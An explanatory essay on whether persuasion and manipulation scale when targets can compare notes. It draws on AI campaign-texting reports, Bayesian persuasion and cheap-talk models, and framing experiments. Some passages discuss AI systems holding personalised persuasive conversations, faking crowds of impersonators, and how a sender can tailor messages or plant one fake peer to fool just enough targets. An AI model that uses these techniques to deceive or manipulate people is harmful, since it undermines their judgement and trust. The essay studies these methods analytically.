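# Does Persuasion Scale When Its Targets Can Talk to One Another?

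## What does it mean for persuasion to scale, and what can targets tell each other?

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not. Researchers mostly study it one person at a time, by having someone read a message or talk to a persuader and then measuring what changed. Outside a study, people also talk to each other, including to some who have heard from the same persuader.

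A candidate for mayor in a town of ten thousand voters might send private texts to a hundred of them, each with a promise that suits its reader. She tells a shopkeeper that she will add parking outside his door, and she tells a cyclist that she will replace the parked cars on the same street with a bike lane. If the two meet a week later and each mentions the promise, she has probably lost two votes, and will lose more once the story spreads. But if, after the same texts, they say only that they like her and plan to vote for her, both may come away a little surer of their choice.

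She is the sender, meaning the person, organisation or AI system that tries to persuade. The shopkeeper and the cyclist are her targets. Her texts are private messages. Only one target sees each text, so she can tell the next target something different. A promise made from the town hall stage would be a public message, which all targets see and know the others see. Targets compare notes when they tell one another what they heard, what happened to them or what they concluded.

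If the candidate knows she can't keep both promises, her texts are also manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the target can examine. The exact border is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three groups, which see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and it finds awkward cases for each. Nagging, for instance, looks manipulative to many people, yet it is neither hidden nor a trick. The difference between trickery and pressure matters when targets can talk to each other. A trick usually depends on the target not knowing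 something, and a friend may know it. A guilt trip works openly, so a friend who points it out may be telling the target nothing new.

Akbulut and colleagues also call manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning one between two parties. They were arguing, reasonably, that a test of manipulation needs a real human as the target. But the mayoral race has at least three parties, and the sender is absent from the conversation that may decide the race.

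### Three meanings of scale

When people say that persuasion scales, they may mean that a sender can reach more targets, that the effect on each target holds up as the number of targets grows, that the effect lasts after the message ends, or that it spreads to people who never received the message. Any of these can be true without the others.

Reach is the easiest part of scaling to show. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (NPR, 2026) reports that AI platforms now train bots to sound like a political candidate and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once, collecting information about what each voter wants. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that campaigns use such texting to hear from more people and sometimes to persuade them. None of this establishes that any voter changed her mind, or even read a message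 to the end. Exposure, which means that a message reaches a person and gets their attention, is a separate hurdle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

An idea normally reaches millions of people through other people: the sender persuades some, and they persuade others. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) argue that an AI system could skip this chain if it could hold a convincing personal conversation with everyone. It could then shift mass opinion in a short time, and they worry that political institutions would be unprepared for the shock. Bennett and Manheim (2006), in *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, had already described American public communication as moving from a "two-step flow", in which media messages pass through people's social contacts, to a "one-step flow"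 aimed straight at individuals. AI adds the ability to reply to each person, at a price that keeps falling. *Polarization by Design* (2025) starts from the same change: the tools for shaping mass opinion used to be blunt and slow, and AI makes persuasion cheaper.

The argument is good on speed and cost. A chain of people is slow and garbles the message, and anyone in it can refuse to pass the message on. But the people in the chain also vouch for what they pass on, and a sender who contacts targets directly loses that endorsement. More importantly, targets who hear directly from an AI system can still talk to their friends, even though the sender no longer needs them to.

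This bears on whether the effect per target holds up. A hundred texts in a town of ten thousand reach one voter in a hundred. Suppose the candidate picks them at random, and every voter talks politics with ten others. The chance that a given target has at least one fellow target among those ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 percent. Now let her send two thousand texts, one for every fifth voter. The chance becomes 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89 percent. She has multiplied her reach by twenty, and a chance meeting like the one in the bakery has become the normal case. The share of a target's circle that the sender has reached does the work here, and the total number of messages doesn't. Someone who gets one of a million texts scattered across a continent may be less likely to know a fellow target than someone who gets one of two thousand in a single town. (Real senders don't pick at random and real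 friends tend to resemble each other, so the true figures could be a good deal higher or lower.)

Drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland, Burtell and Woodside warn that a person can seem persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour. How long the effect must last depends on the sender. The candidate needs it to last until polling day, while a swindler needs it to last only until the bank transfer clears. Describing how persuasion spreads requires two more terms. The direct effect of a message is the change it causes in the person who received it. Spillover is the change it causes in people who did not receive it, through contact with those who did.

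### What passes between targets, and who is listening

The shopkeeper could pass on several things, including the message itself. He can show the cyclist his phone, and she can compare his text with hers.

Another is his experience, for example that he voted for the candidate and never got the parking, or that he invested and never got his money back. Experience is strong evidence, but it tends to arrive late. The election is in May, and the broken promise comes to light in the autumn. A sender who needs each target only once therefore has little to fear from a target's experience unless new targets hear from old ones.

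Or he can share just his verdict. "She's all right, I'm voting for her" takes four seconds to say and contains no reasons.

Economists who study social learning make similar distinctions. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, list conversation, the consequences of other people's actions, and the actions themselves as things people learn from. (An action is roughly a verdict that others can see.) They also explain information cascades, in which sensible people can go wrong by copying those before them. For example, people might decide one after another whether to invest, each with a private hint that is right more often than not, and each seeing what the earlier ones did but not why. If the first two invest, the third does best to invest as well, even when her own hint says no, because the evidence behind their choices outweighs it.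 The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from her choice. Everyone after her copies too, so all their decisions depend on what the first two people thought. If people can also see each other's hints, the group's belief gets closer and closer to the truth as more people join.

That result depends on the hints being independent, which they aren't when one sender writes them all. Ten friends who received the same text have only one piece of evidence between them, even if it feels like more.

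So it matters who else is in the queue. If it is a neighbour whom the sender never reached, the shopkeeper may pass the promise on to her, which is spillover, or she may know the state of the council's road budget and talk him out of believing it. If it is another shopkeeper who got the same text, the two will tend to confirm each other, even though they have a single source, unless the text pretended to be personal. If they find out that fifty shopkeepers got the same warm note, each "just for you", that could hurt the candidate even if every word of it were true.

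A target might also talk to someone with a different message, like the cyclist. Senders do take this risk. The Hill reported in *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel* (2024) that one political fundraising group ran ads in Michigan that stressed Kamala Harris's support for Israel, and ads in Pennsylvania that accused her of failing to support it. In *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims* (2024), 404 Media used targeting data that Snapchat publishes to show that the Michigan ads went to ZIP codes with relatively many Muslim voters and the Pennsylvania ads to ZIP codes with relatively many Jewish voters. People in those two places rarely meet. Reporters compared the ads for them, but this helps only the voters who see the reporting.

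A persuader can send different messages to different targets without contradicting itself. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad praising a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another promoting a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Both descriptions could be accurate. A voter who saw the ads together would learn little about either man but might wonder what the ads' funders wanted. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, uses a formal model to argue that a politician can also win over voters who want opposite things by selectively revealing different true information to each side, and that making every ad public would remove this advantage.

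Messages can also be private to a whole group. One of Titova's examples is a civil rights pamphlet that John F. Kennedy's campaign sent to African American churches in 1960, in two million copies. Members of a congregation could discuss it as much as they liked, mostly with people who had the same pamphlet. That is like-minded discussion, talk among people who hold the same view or got the same message. Mixed discussion is talk among people who hold different views or got different messages. People who share a view have usually received the same message, because senders write the same thing to people who think alike. The shopkeeper and the cyclist in the bakery are an exception, because they agree about the candidate only because she told them opposite things. Their discussion is like-minded as long as they only share their opinions of her, and it becomes mixed when somebody takes out a phone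 and shows what she wrote.

### Does talk check the sender or work for her?

Targets may be harder to persuade when they can talk to one another. People who were told different versions of a lie can compare them and notice the discrepancies. Friends can offer counterarguments that a target would not have thought of alone, and someone who has already lost money can warn others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists exposure to competing viewpoints among the reasons AI influence may be harder in the world than in the laboratory. If this is right, a test on one isolated person overstates the sender's influence.

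The rival expectation is that targets who talk to each other help the sender. They carry her message to people she could not reach, at no cost to her, and listeners may trust a friend when they would have ignored a stranger. Agreement also persuades through what psychologists call social proof, in which people take the fact that others believe or do something as a sign that it is right. Burtell and Woodside add that a sender can fake this agreement, since AI could supply cheap crowds of impersonators. Each of these fake peers is an account or agent, run by or for the sender, that poses as another ordinary person. If this expectation is right, the test on an isolated person underestimates how persuasive the sender is.

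The camp that sees talk as a check on persuasion assumes that people know different things and share them, while the camp that thinks talk helps the sender assumes that people know the same things, or don't say what they know, and mostly exchange conclusions. Both camps also assume that people talk at all, which a victim of fraud may be too embarrassed to do.

### How experimenters measure persuasion

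To measure a message's effect, an experimenter compares people who received it with a control group who did not. People are assigned to the groups at random, so the groups start out alike apart from luck, and anything else that moves opinion during the study should affect both. The measured effect also depends on what the control group gets instead of the message. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, some participants chatted with an AI model that argued for one side, while the control group turned over information cards that also leaned to one side. The comparison therefore shows what the conversation did beyond the effect of slanted reading, not what it would have done to someone who read nothing.

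Researchers often report the result in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 40 percent of the control group and 46 percent of the people who got the text support the candidate, the effect is 6 percentage points, which is a 15 percent increase over the control group. Some researchers instead ask people how strongly they agree on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the average shift in points. A six-point shift could mean that a few people changed their minds completely or that everyone moved slightly.

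In a survey experiment, people agree to take part, read or hear the message because the researcher asks them to, and usually answer questions straight afterwards. Nearly everyone is therefore exposed to the message, and almost nobody can discuss it before answering. Akbulut and colleagues also forbade participants to leave the browser window, so that nobody could look up the study's invented charities. In a field experiment, people receive the message in ordinary life, as a text, a leaflet or a knock at the door, and the researcher later looks at votes, purchases or a separate survey. Many recipients never read it, which lowers the average effect. Those who do read it can talk about it, and some will talk to people in the control group. If the shopkeeper shows his text to a neighbour in the control group and she decides to support the candidate, the gap between the groups narrows, and the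 message looks less effective than it was.

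## What does game theory predict when targets share their messages?

The candidate in the mayoral race carelessly wrote her texts as if the shopkeeper and the cyclist would never meet. A cleverer sender would expect her targets to compare messages and plan for it. Game theorists have worked out how well she could do, even against targets who reason perfectly and know what she is doing. Their models build on a simpler case with one sender and one target.

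### Persuading someone who knows your game

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to get each case right, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone without evidence and convict 30 percent with perfect evidence.

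The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect investigation. He chooses witnesses and forensic tests that make every guilty defendant look guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones then look guilty. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, so she knows that half of the defendants with an incriminating result are guilty. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

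Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a belief should shift when new evidence arrives. The rule limits the sender because the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all cases, must equal the 30 percent she started with. Here she is at 50 percent in six cases out of ten and at zero in the other four. But her decisions needn't average out the same way, because she convicts as surely at 50 percent as at 99. The prosecutor therefore has no reason to raise her belief above 50 percent.

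This strategy works only if the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and must report whatever it finds, including results that hurt him. Few senders outside a courtroom are bound this way.

### Nine clients and a product that is probably bad

*Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) adds more targets and lets them talk to one another. A company has new software that is good with probability 1/3 and otherwise bad. Each of nine potential clients adopts it if she thinks it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The company succeeds if at least five adopt, because the product will then spread by itself. It commits to a rule for sending each client a private report that reads "good" or "bad", and the clients know the rule. If the reports were always true, the company would succeed a third of the time.

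Suppose first that the clients never talk. The best rule for the company is to send everyone "good" when the software is good. When the software is bad, the company picks five clients at random nine times out of ten, and sends them "good" and the other four "bad". The tenth time, everyone gets "bad". A client who reads "good" has two possibilities to weigh. The software may be good, which has probability 1/3. Or it may be bad and she is one of the five, which has probability 2/3 × 9/10 × 5/9, also 1/3. The odds are even, so she adopts. The company's success rate is

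1/3 + 2/3 × 9/10 = 14/15, or about 93 percent.

A client will act on the word "good" only if the company calls a bad product "good" at most half of the time. With nine clients, the company can therefore fool at most 4.5 of them on average when the product is bad. It needs five at once, so it does best to fool exactly five, which it can do 4.5/5 = 90 percent of the time. Fooling a sixth client as well would gain it nothing and would mean succeeding less often.

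Now let everyone talk to everyone. A single "bad" among the nine reports gives the game away, so the company has to send all nine clients the same report, which amounts to a public message. It can still call a bad product "good" half of the time, but each time it fools nine people when five would do. The success rate drops to

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

In the cases so far, talk protects the clients, as expected. The effects are stranger when only some clients share their messages. Suppose eight of the clients form four pairs and the ninth is alone. Partners see the same two reports and make the same decision, so the company can get exactly five adopters only by fooling two pairs and the ninth client, who will tolerate being fooled at most half of the time when the product is bad. When it is bad, the company therefore fools five clients half of the time, fools three pairs another third of the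 time, which is the most the pairs will still tolerate, and gives up in the remaining sixth. Its overall success rate is 8/9.

Then seat all nine in a circle and have each client show her report to both neighbours. There are now nine links between clients where there were four, and yet the company is back at 14/15. When the product is bad, it usually sends "good" to seven clients in a row and "bad" to the other two. The five in the middle of the run see three "good" reports each and adopt. The two at the ends of the run see a "bad" next door and don't. Exactly five adopt, with no waste. (The proof in the paper describes a run of five, which would fool only three people, but with seven the result holds.)

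| Who talks | Links | Success if the product is bad | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 90% | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four pairs | 4 | 83% | 8/9 (89%) |
| A circle | 9 | 90% | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everyone | 36 | 50% | 2/3 (67%) |

Pairs hurt the company because the two clients in each pair act together, and groups of two can't add up to exactly five, the number it needs to fool. In the circle, each client has some reports in common with each neighbour, but no two clients see the same three, so the company can again fool exactly as many as it needs. The clients therefore end up with a bad product more often than they do in pairs. They would do best if everyone talked to everyone.

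How much sharing messages protects the clients depends on the company's goal. With *n* clients and *k* adopters needed, Kerman and colleagues' formulas give the company a success rate of (1 + *n*/*k*) times the prior probability (here 1/3) when nobody talks, and twice the prior when everybody does. If all the targets talk, a sender who needs half of them succeeds a third less often, while a sender who needs all of them does just as well as before. A company that wants to sell as many copies as possible also does just as well, since it can expect an average of six adopters out of nine whether or not the clients talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that when the sender's payoff is the sum of her targets' decisions, and each target cares only about her own decision, persuading a group is the same problem as persuading one person, repeated for each target.

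So in this model talk helps against a sender who needs a certain number of people on a certain day, as a candidate does, and much less against one who collects victims one at a time. (All nine clients want the same thing, though. The shopkeeper and the cyclist don't, and a sender who tells them opposite things has more to lose.)

### Who hears everything that someone else hears?

In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) found the general condition behind the circle result. One target information-dominates another if she sees every message the other sees. If no target in a network dominates any other, the sender can do as well as with fully private messages, whatever the sender and targets want or initially believe. When friends show each other their messages, the condition holds if, for any two friends, each has another friend whom the other lacks.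 This is true of a circle of four or more people, but not of a pair or a group in which everyone talks to everyone.

The proof uses a technique from cryptography. Suppose the sender wants to tell Ann something through a channel that Bob also reads. The sender scrambles the message with a random key and sends the key through a channel that Ann reads and Bob doesn't. Such a channel must exist, because the proof assumes that Bob doesn't read every channel Ann reads. Without the key, Bob learns nothing from the scrambled message. By Babichenko and colleagues' formula, 23 channels would be enough to send private messages to a million people, if each person follows a different set of eleven.

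Voters probably don't decode campaign texts like this, so the theorem is best read as a limit on what talk can guarantee. If each report in the circle of nine travels two or three places in each direction, still nobody dominates anybody, and the company could in principle keep its 14/15. It falls back to 2/3 only when reports travel four places and everyone has seen everything.

A person who hears every message does lower the sender's success rate. If one client sees all nine reports and the other eight talk only to her, the company can do no better than to give up on her and focus on the other eight, and its success rate falls to 13/15. Each additional client who sees every report lowers the rate by another 1/15, until with four such clients it reaches 2/3, the same as under complete openness.

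One such person does surprisingly little damage, given that she talks to all the others and knows whenever the company is pushing a bad product. She doesn't warn them because, in the model, people show each other the reports they received but never share their conclusions. The company's success on the circle depends on the same restriction, since four of the nine clients know the product is bad and two of them sit next to someone who is about to adopt it. The company couldn't avoid this with a better rule. Kerman and colleagues prove that, whenever the company does as well as with private messages, a bad product succeeds with exactly five clients persuaded and the other four certain that it is bad. If every client has some chain of contacts to every other, at least one of the persuaded five must have a friend who knows the product is bad. If that friend said so, the company would be one adopter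 short.

The finding that more links can help the sender holds when people share evidence but not their verdicts. In the bakery, people mostly share verdicts without the evidence behind them.

Kerman and colleagues also assume that the sender knows exactly who talks to whom, and that messages spread automatically. *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) drops both assumptions. Its sender can directly contact only a few people in a huge, partly random network, and people pass a message on only if it persuaded them. In Zhang's example, a firm with a new drug would like to show its trial results to sceptical customers but hide them from customers who already believe in the drug, because a bad result could put the believers off.

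A firm that cares about its average result does at least as well with a public announcement as with messages that customers pass to their friends, unless the sceptics are sufficiently better connected than the believers. It doesn't help the firm if believers mostly know other believers, because good news then reaches the people who need it least. A firm that wants to avoid risk may still prefer the network, because a customer who hears nothing can't tell whether there was no good news or no friend passed it on, so silence puts her off less. The firm can then send good news more often, though fewer people will hear it each time.

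Much of the sender's gain from clever targeting thus depends on knowing who talks to whom, which most senders don't (a social media platform might). Some of the gain can remain without that knowledge. Kerman and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Liporace in which a sender who knows only how many contacts people have can also gain when people talk more.

### When nothing binds the sender

If the company can't commit to a reporting rule, its success rate falls from 14/15 to zero. Once it knows that the software is bad, it would rather send "good", whatever rule it announced. The clients expect this and ignore the reports. Since they start out thinking that the software is probably bad, they never adopt it. The company would do better, with a success rate of 1/3, if it always told the truth and could prove it.

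Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings in which commitment is realistic: American law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, medical researchers register trials before enrolling anyone, and a drinks maker can hold a taste test in public. They also show that a sender without commitment can never do better than one who has it, so 14/15 is an upper bound for the nine-client case. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, for almost all preferences, a sender gains from commitment exactly when her best rule must include a random draw, as the prosecutor's does with his three-in-seven chance.

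A candidate who texts voters has no such rule to show them. Her promises are cheap talk, meaning claims that she can make freely and that nobody can check in time. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) found in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that whether a listener should believe such claims can depend on who else is listening.

Suppose the candidate sides with either the shopkeepers or the cyclists, and only she knows which. Support from a group she will later satisfy is worth 3 to her, because that group will back her again. Support from a group she will later disappoint is worth 1. If she talks to each group separately, she tells each that she is on its side, because 1 is better than nothing. Both groups know she would say this either way, so they learn nothing from it. If she speaks to them together, she can claim only one side. The true claim gets her 3 and the false one gets her 1, so she tells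 the truth, and both groups can believe her.

Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, in which the candidate's temptations to lie pull in opposite directions and cancel out. She might also be honest with one group anyway, and that relationship might matter enough to keep her honest when the other group listens in. But a second audience can also make a speaker less honest. A referee may be less frank in a letter of recommendation if its subject will read it, and statesmen who negotiate in public may just posture. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a sender who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together. This doesn't hold in general. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the sender three possible types instead of two and found cases in which the sender would be honest with each audience in private but not with both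 in public.

If the candidate knows that shopkeepers and cyclists show each other her private texts, those texts are effectively public. By this argument, sharing stops her from pleasing both groups, but it also gives the group she really means to help some reason to believe her.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested this with 48 Princeton students, paid according to their choices. In each round, a student acting as sender learned whether the state was heads or tails and sent a one-word message about it, first to one receiver at a time and in later rounds to two at once. Receivers then chose an action whose payoff depended on the true state. In the game designed for mutual discipline, senders told the truth 43 percent of the time to one receiver alone and 63 percent of the time to the other alone. At 50 percent, a message carries no information. When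 both receivers were listening, senders told the truth 94 percent of the time.

The receivers had more trouble judging when to trust the message. In one game the sender had good reason to be honest with the first receiver, and this kept her honest in front of the second, whose interests clashed with hers. Senders told the truth 92 percent of the time, but the second receiver acted on the message only 17 percent of the time. In another game, adding a hostile second receiver reduced how often senders told the truth from 97 percent to 80 percent. The friendly receiver then acted on the message only 22 percent of the time, down from 97 percent when he was the only receiver, though he would have earned more by trusting it.

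Battaglini and Makarov think that receivers looked at their own dealings with the sender and partly overlooked the other receiver. Such mistakes became rarer as the students gained experience. Voters get little practice with any one candidate, so they may well miss that another audience is keeping her honest or tempting her to lie.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The nine clients who share everything hold nine identical reports, and they are careful enough to treat them as one piece of evidence. Real people often can't do this, because they would have to remember who heard what from whom through several rounds of talk. In a 2003 paper, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel modelled people who don't keep track and treat each repetition as partly new information. They called this persuasion bias. In such a group, a person's influence depends on how many people listen to her and how many listen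 to them, as well as on how much she knows.

This mistake changes the result of the nine-client example. When everyone talks and the company follows its best rule, it is twice as likely to report "good" when the software is good as when it is bad. A careful client starts at odds of 1 to 2 that the software is good and doubles them once, to even odds. A careless client doubles them again for each friend who shows her the same report, reaching 2 to 1 after one friend and 256 to 1 after all eight.

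The company doesn't need that much confidence, so it can make each report weaker. Suppose the clients know how often the company calls a bad product "good" but mistake their nine reports for nine separate tests. Then the company can call a bad product "good" 93 percent of the time, and nine such reports together will still give a client even odds that the product is good. The company's overall success rate is now 95 percent, compared with 67 percent when careful clients share everything and 93 percent when clients never talk, so clients who make this mistake would be better off not talking.

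People can also go wrong together without miscounting the evidence. In the information cascades that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992, each person copies those before her. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a scheme that is in fact bad. Each has a private hint that is right 60 percent of the time, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. The group settles on investing 37 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 40 percent chance that one investor goes wrong on her own hint.

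Suppose a sender bribes the first person in the queue to invest, or puts a fake peer in that place, and no one suspects it. The chance that everyone after a certain point invests then rises to 81 percent, although the sender has paid for only one person.

One credible test result can be enough to change such a crowd's mind, because sensible people know that its consensus rests on very little evidence.

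### Targets who don't know the rule

In the nine-client example, each client is hard to fool more than half of the time because she knows that the company may have sent others a different report and allows for it. Real targets have usually never thought about what the sender tells other people, so the shopkeeper who reads that he will get his parking believes it.

If the targets are like him, the company can simply send "good" to all nine clients every time, and they will all adopt the software. Comparing reports won't help them, because all nine are the same. They would need to hear from someone who has used the software or knows something about it from another source.

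Sharing messages protects trusting people only from a sender who tells them different things. If she expects them to share, she can tell everyone the same lie. A candidate could no longer promise some voters parking and others a bike lane in its place, but she could still promise the whole town a tax cut she doesn't intend to make.

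## What happens to a message's effect when people talk it over?

The nine software clients in the game-theory example pass on their reports word for word and never argue about them. People remember half of an article, get a detail wrong, hear an objection they hadn't thought of and then change the subject. Druckman and Nelson's experiment in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003) comes closest to showing what such conversations do to a message's effect.

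### One reform, two articles

Their 261 participants considered campaign finance reform, which would limit the money that donors can give to parties and candidates. One article presented the reform as a question of free speech, giving a reason to oppose limits because donating is a way of expressing a view. Another presented it as a question of special interests, giving a reason to support limits because donations buy influence. Researchers call this framing. A sender emphasises one consideration over the others, which is possible without saying anything false.

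Some readers gave their opinion of the reform without discussing it. Others first talked in small groups, in which either everyone had read the same article or some had read one article and some the other. The two articles and three arrangements made six conditions, and people in a seventh read neither article and served as a baseline.

Among people who didn't discuss the reform, opinions depended on which article they had read. This effect persisted when people discussed the reform with readers of the same article, but disappeared when the groups included readers of different articles.

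The effect here is the gap between the two sets of readers, and that gap can close in more than one way. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people who read nothing rate the reform at 5 out of 10, free-speech readers at 4 and special-interest readers at 6. If a mixed discussion brings everyone to 5, neither message has a remaining effect. If it brings everyone to 6 because the special-interest readers argued more persuasively, the gap is also zero, but the special-interest message has spread to people who never read it. A sender who wants to know whether discussion will hurt their message therefore needs to know where the group ended up as well as whether its members agree.

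Druckman and Nelson also asked participants for their opinions again about ten days later, and found that framing effects generally didn't last. So mixed discussion immediately eliminated an effect that would soon have faded anyway. That matters a good deal to a sender who needs a decision the same afternoon, but less to one whose election is months away, since she would have to repeat the message regardless.

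In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman studied a starker kind of framing, in which two descriptions mean the same thing. The best-known example comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people, and the authorities can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In their 1981 paper, 72 percent of people chose the certain option. When the same option was worded as 400 certain deaths, 22 percent chose it.

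Druckman showed some people one wording of problems of this sort, showed others the opposite wording as well, and had others discuss the problems in groups. Seeing both wordings greatly weakened the effect and often eliminated it, and so did talking to people who had seen the other wording. This suggests that mixed discussion worked largely by exposing people to the rival message, which a leaflet could also have done. Discussion is less likely to weaken the message of a sender who has no rival and tells everyone the same thing.

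### Why do some like-minded groups go further?

Discussion among like-minded people didn't change the message's effect in Druckman and Nelson's experiment, but in a Colorado study it made opinions more extreme. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put 63 citizens into small groups in Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Every group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of a group also agreed with one another more than before, even when they gave their opinions anonymously, so politeness alone doesn't explain the agreement.

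Psychologists call it group polarisation when people who lean the same way talk and end up leaning further in that direction. They have two main explanations for it.

One way discussion can make people surer of their views is by exposing them to new arguments. Imagine three neighbours who lean towards a climate treaty. Each knows two reasons for it and one against. If their reasons in favour are all different and their reason against is the same, then after talking each knows six reasons for the treaty and still only one against, so all three have grounds to be surer than they were. But if all three took their two reasons in favour from the same leaflet, each still knows only two reasons for the treaty and one against.

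The other explanation is social comparison. People like to hold the opinions that their group admires, and to hold them a little more firmly than average. Suppose the neighbours rate their support at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and the one at 6 had thought of himself as unusually green. When he learns that he is the least green of them, he may move up to 7 or 8 without hearing any arguments.

Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments on both explanations in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur, with arguments having the larger effect on average.

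The leaflet case helps to reconcile Colorado with the campaign finance experiment. Druckman and Nelson assigned their articles at random, so people who had read the same article could still differ in their politics, and they had little new to tell each other about what they had read. The Boulder liberals shared similar politics but no common text, and each had built up separate reasons for their views over the years. Talk adds most in a group like that. Both groups can be called "like-minded", but a sender should expect talk to affect her message differently in each. If she sends one message to a hundred people chosen at random, those who meet will mostly leave its effect unchanged. If she sends it to people who already agree with each other, as Kennedy's campaign did with its pamphlet for churches, they can add their own reasons, which may well suit them better than hers.

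The Colorado experiment had no sender, though. The groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and nobody tried to reverse their views. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a sender who wants to make supporters more fervent than about one who wants to win over opponents.

It also compared people before and after they talked, so it is unclear how much of the change came from talking. Abraham Tesser found in the 1970s that attitudes can grow more extreme when people merely think about them. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how to separate the effects of talking and thinking. The researchers worked with two US senators to recruit several hundred of their constituents to consider immigration reform. Some discussed it online in groups, using an issue guide and short videos. Others worked through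 a questionnaire alone, watching the same videos and facing the same trade-offs. A control group could look at the material or skip it.

Group discussion had almost twice the overall effect of solitary thought. This is an average over dozens of questions about satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and civic attitudes, so it isn't a measure of persuasion. But if solitary thought has roughly half the effect of discussion on persuasion too, then an experimenter who compares people who talked with people who went straight to the questionnaire will overestimate how much of the effect comes from conversation.

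### What the group already believes

People in a group can come up with opposing arguments themselves, without hearing them from a rival sender. Price, Nir and Cappella (2005), in *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions*, observed this in 50 online groups in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. The 235 participants came from a national sample, and their groups had been meeting online about once a month since April. Seventeen groups were conservative, 15 liberal and 18 mixed.

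About twenty minutes into the session, a moderator raised the question of legal recognition for same-sex couples. In 24 groups, the moderator spoke of "civil unions" for gay couples and, five minutes later, asked whether this was a matter of equal rights. In the other 26, the moderator spoke of "homosexual marriage" and asked whether it was a matter of special rights. Supporters of recognition preferred the first wording at the time, and opponents preferred the second. Each group discussed the issue for ten or eleven minutes in total, and the researchers classified nearly a thousand statements by whether they were favourable and whether they gave a reason.

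In every case, the effect of the wording depended on the group's politics. The marriage version tended to push liberal and conservative groups further apart in what they said. Both said more in response to their opponents' framing than to their own, and expressed more ambivalence about it.

In the transcripts, the moderators gave each group one frame, and members brought up the other from memory. One mixed group got the civil-union version, which didn't mention marriage. Within about a minute, one member had brought up Sodom and Gomorrah, and another was arguing that marriage is by definition between a man and a woman. In a liberal group that got the other version, a participant asked why giving people the same rights as everybody else should count as special rights, and attributed the phrase to right-wing politics.

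So a sender who frames an issue for people who dislike her side may only get them talking about it. This applies only to issues that people already know. These groups were already familiar with marriage, but a group that hears about an unfamiliar investment scheme or a new drug has much less knowledge to draw on.

Price and colleagues measured what people said, but they had no groups that saw the wording without discussing it, so they can't show whether talk made the wording more or less effective. Only 44 percent of the statements people made contained an argument for or against. Most of the rest could tell listeners the speaker's position but gave them no reason to adopt it, so listeners had plenty of opportunity for social comparison.

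A group's existing beliefs can also turn a discussion against the person who asked for it. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where ethnic violence has a long history, a radio soap opera promoted cooperation between communities. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck persuaded a radio station to follow it, in randomly chosen areas, with a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss its themes. The stated aim, as quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, was dialogue about conflict reduction and ethnic cooperation.

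Paluck (2010) reported in *Is it better not to talk?* that listeners talked more than people who heard only the soap opera. They were also more intolerant, thought more about their grievances and were less likely to help community members they disliked.

This is often told as a case of talk hardening opinion, and it is, but the opinion was the listeners' own. From the sender's point of view, talk defeated the message. People who live with an old conflict have more to say about what the other side did to them than about a character in a radio play, and once a programme tells them to discuss the subject, they say it. (The talk show was also an additional programme with its own host and content. Some of the harm may have come from what listeners heard on it.)

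Paluck's earlier experiment in Rwanda turned out better. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* describes how one group of Rwandans listened for a year to a soap opera about prejudice and violence in two fictional communities, while a control group listened to one about health. The first group's behavior and their sense of what was normal in their society changed on matters such as intermarriage, trust and open dissent, but their personal beliefs changed little. They had listened together and talked about the story, and Paluck thought these discussions contributed to the effect.

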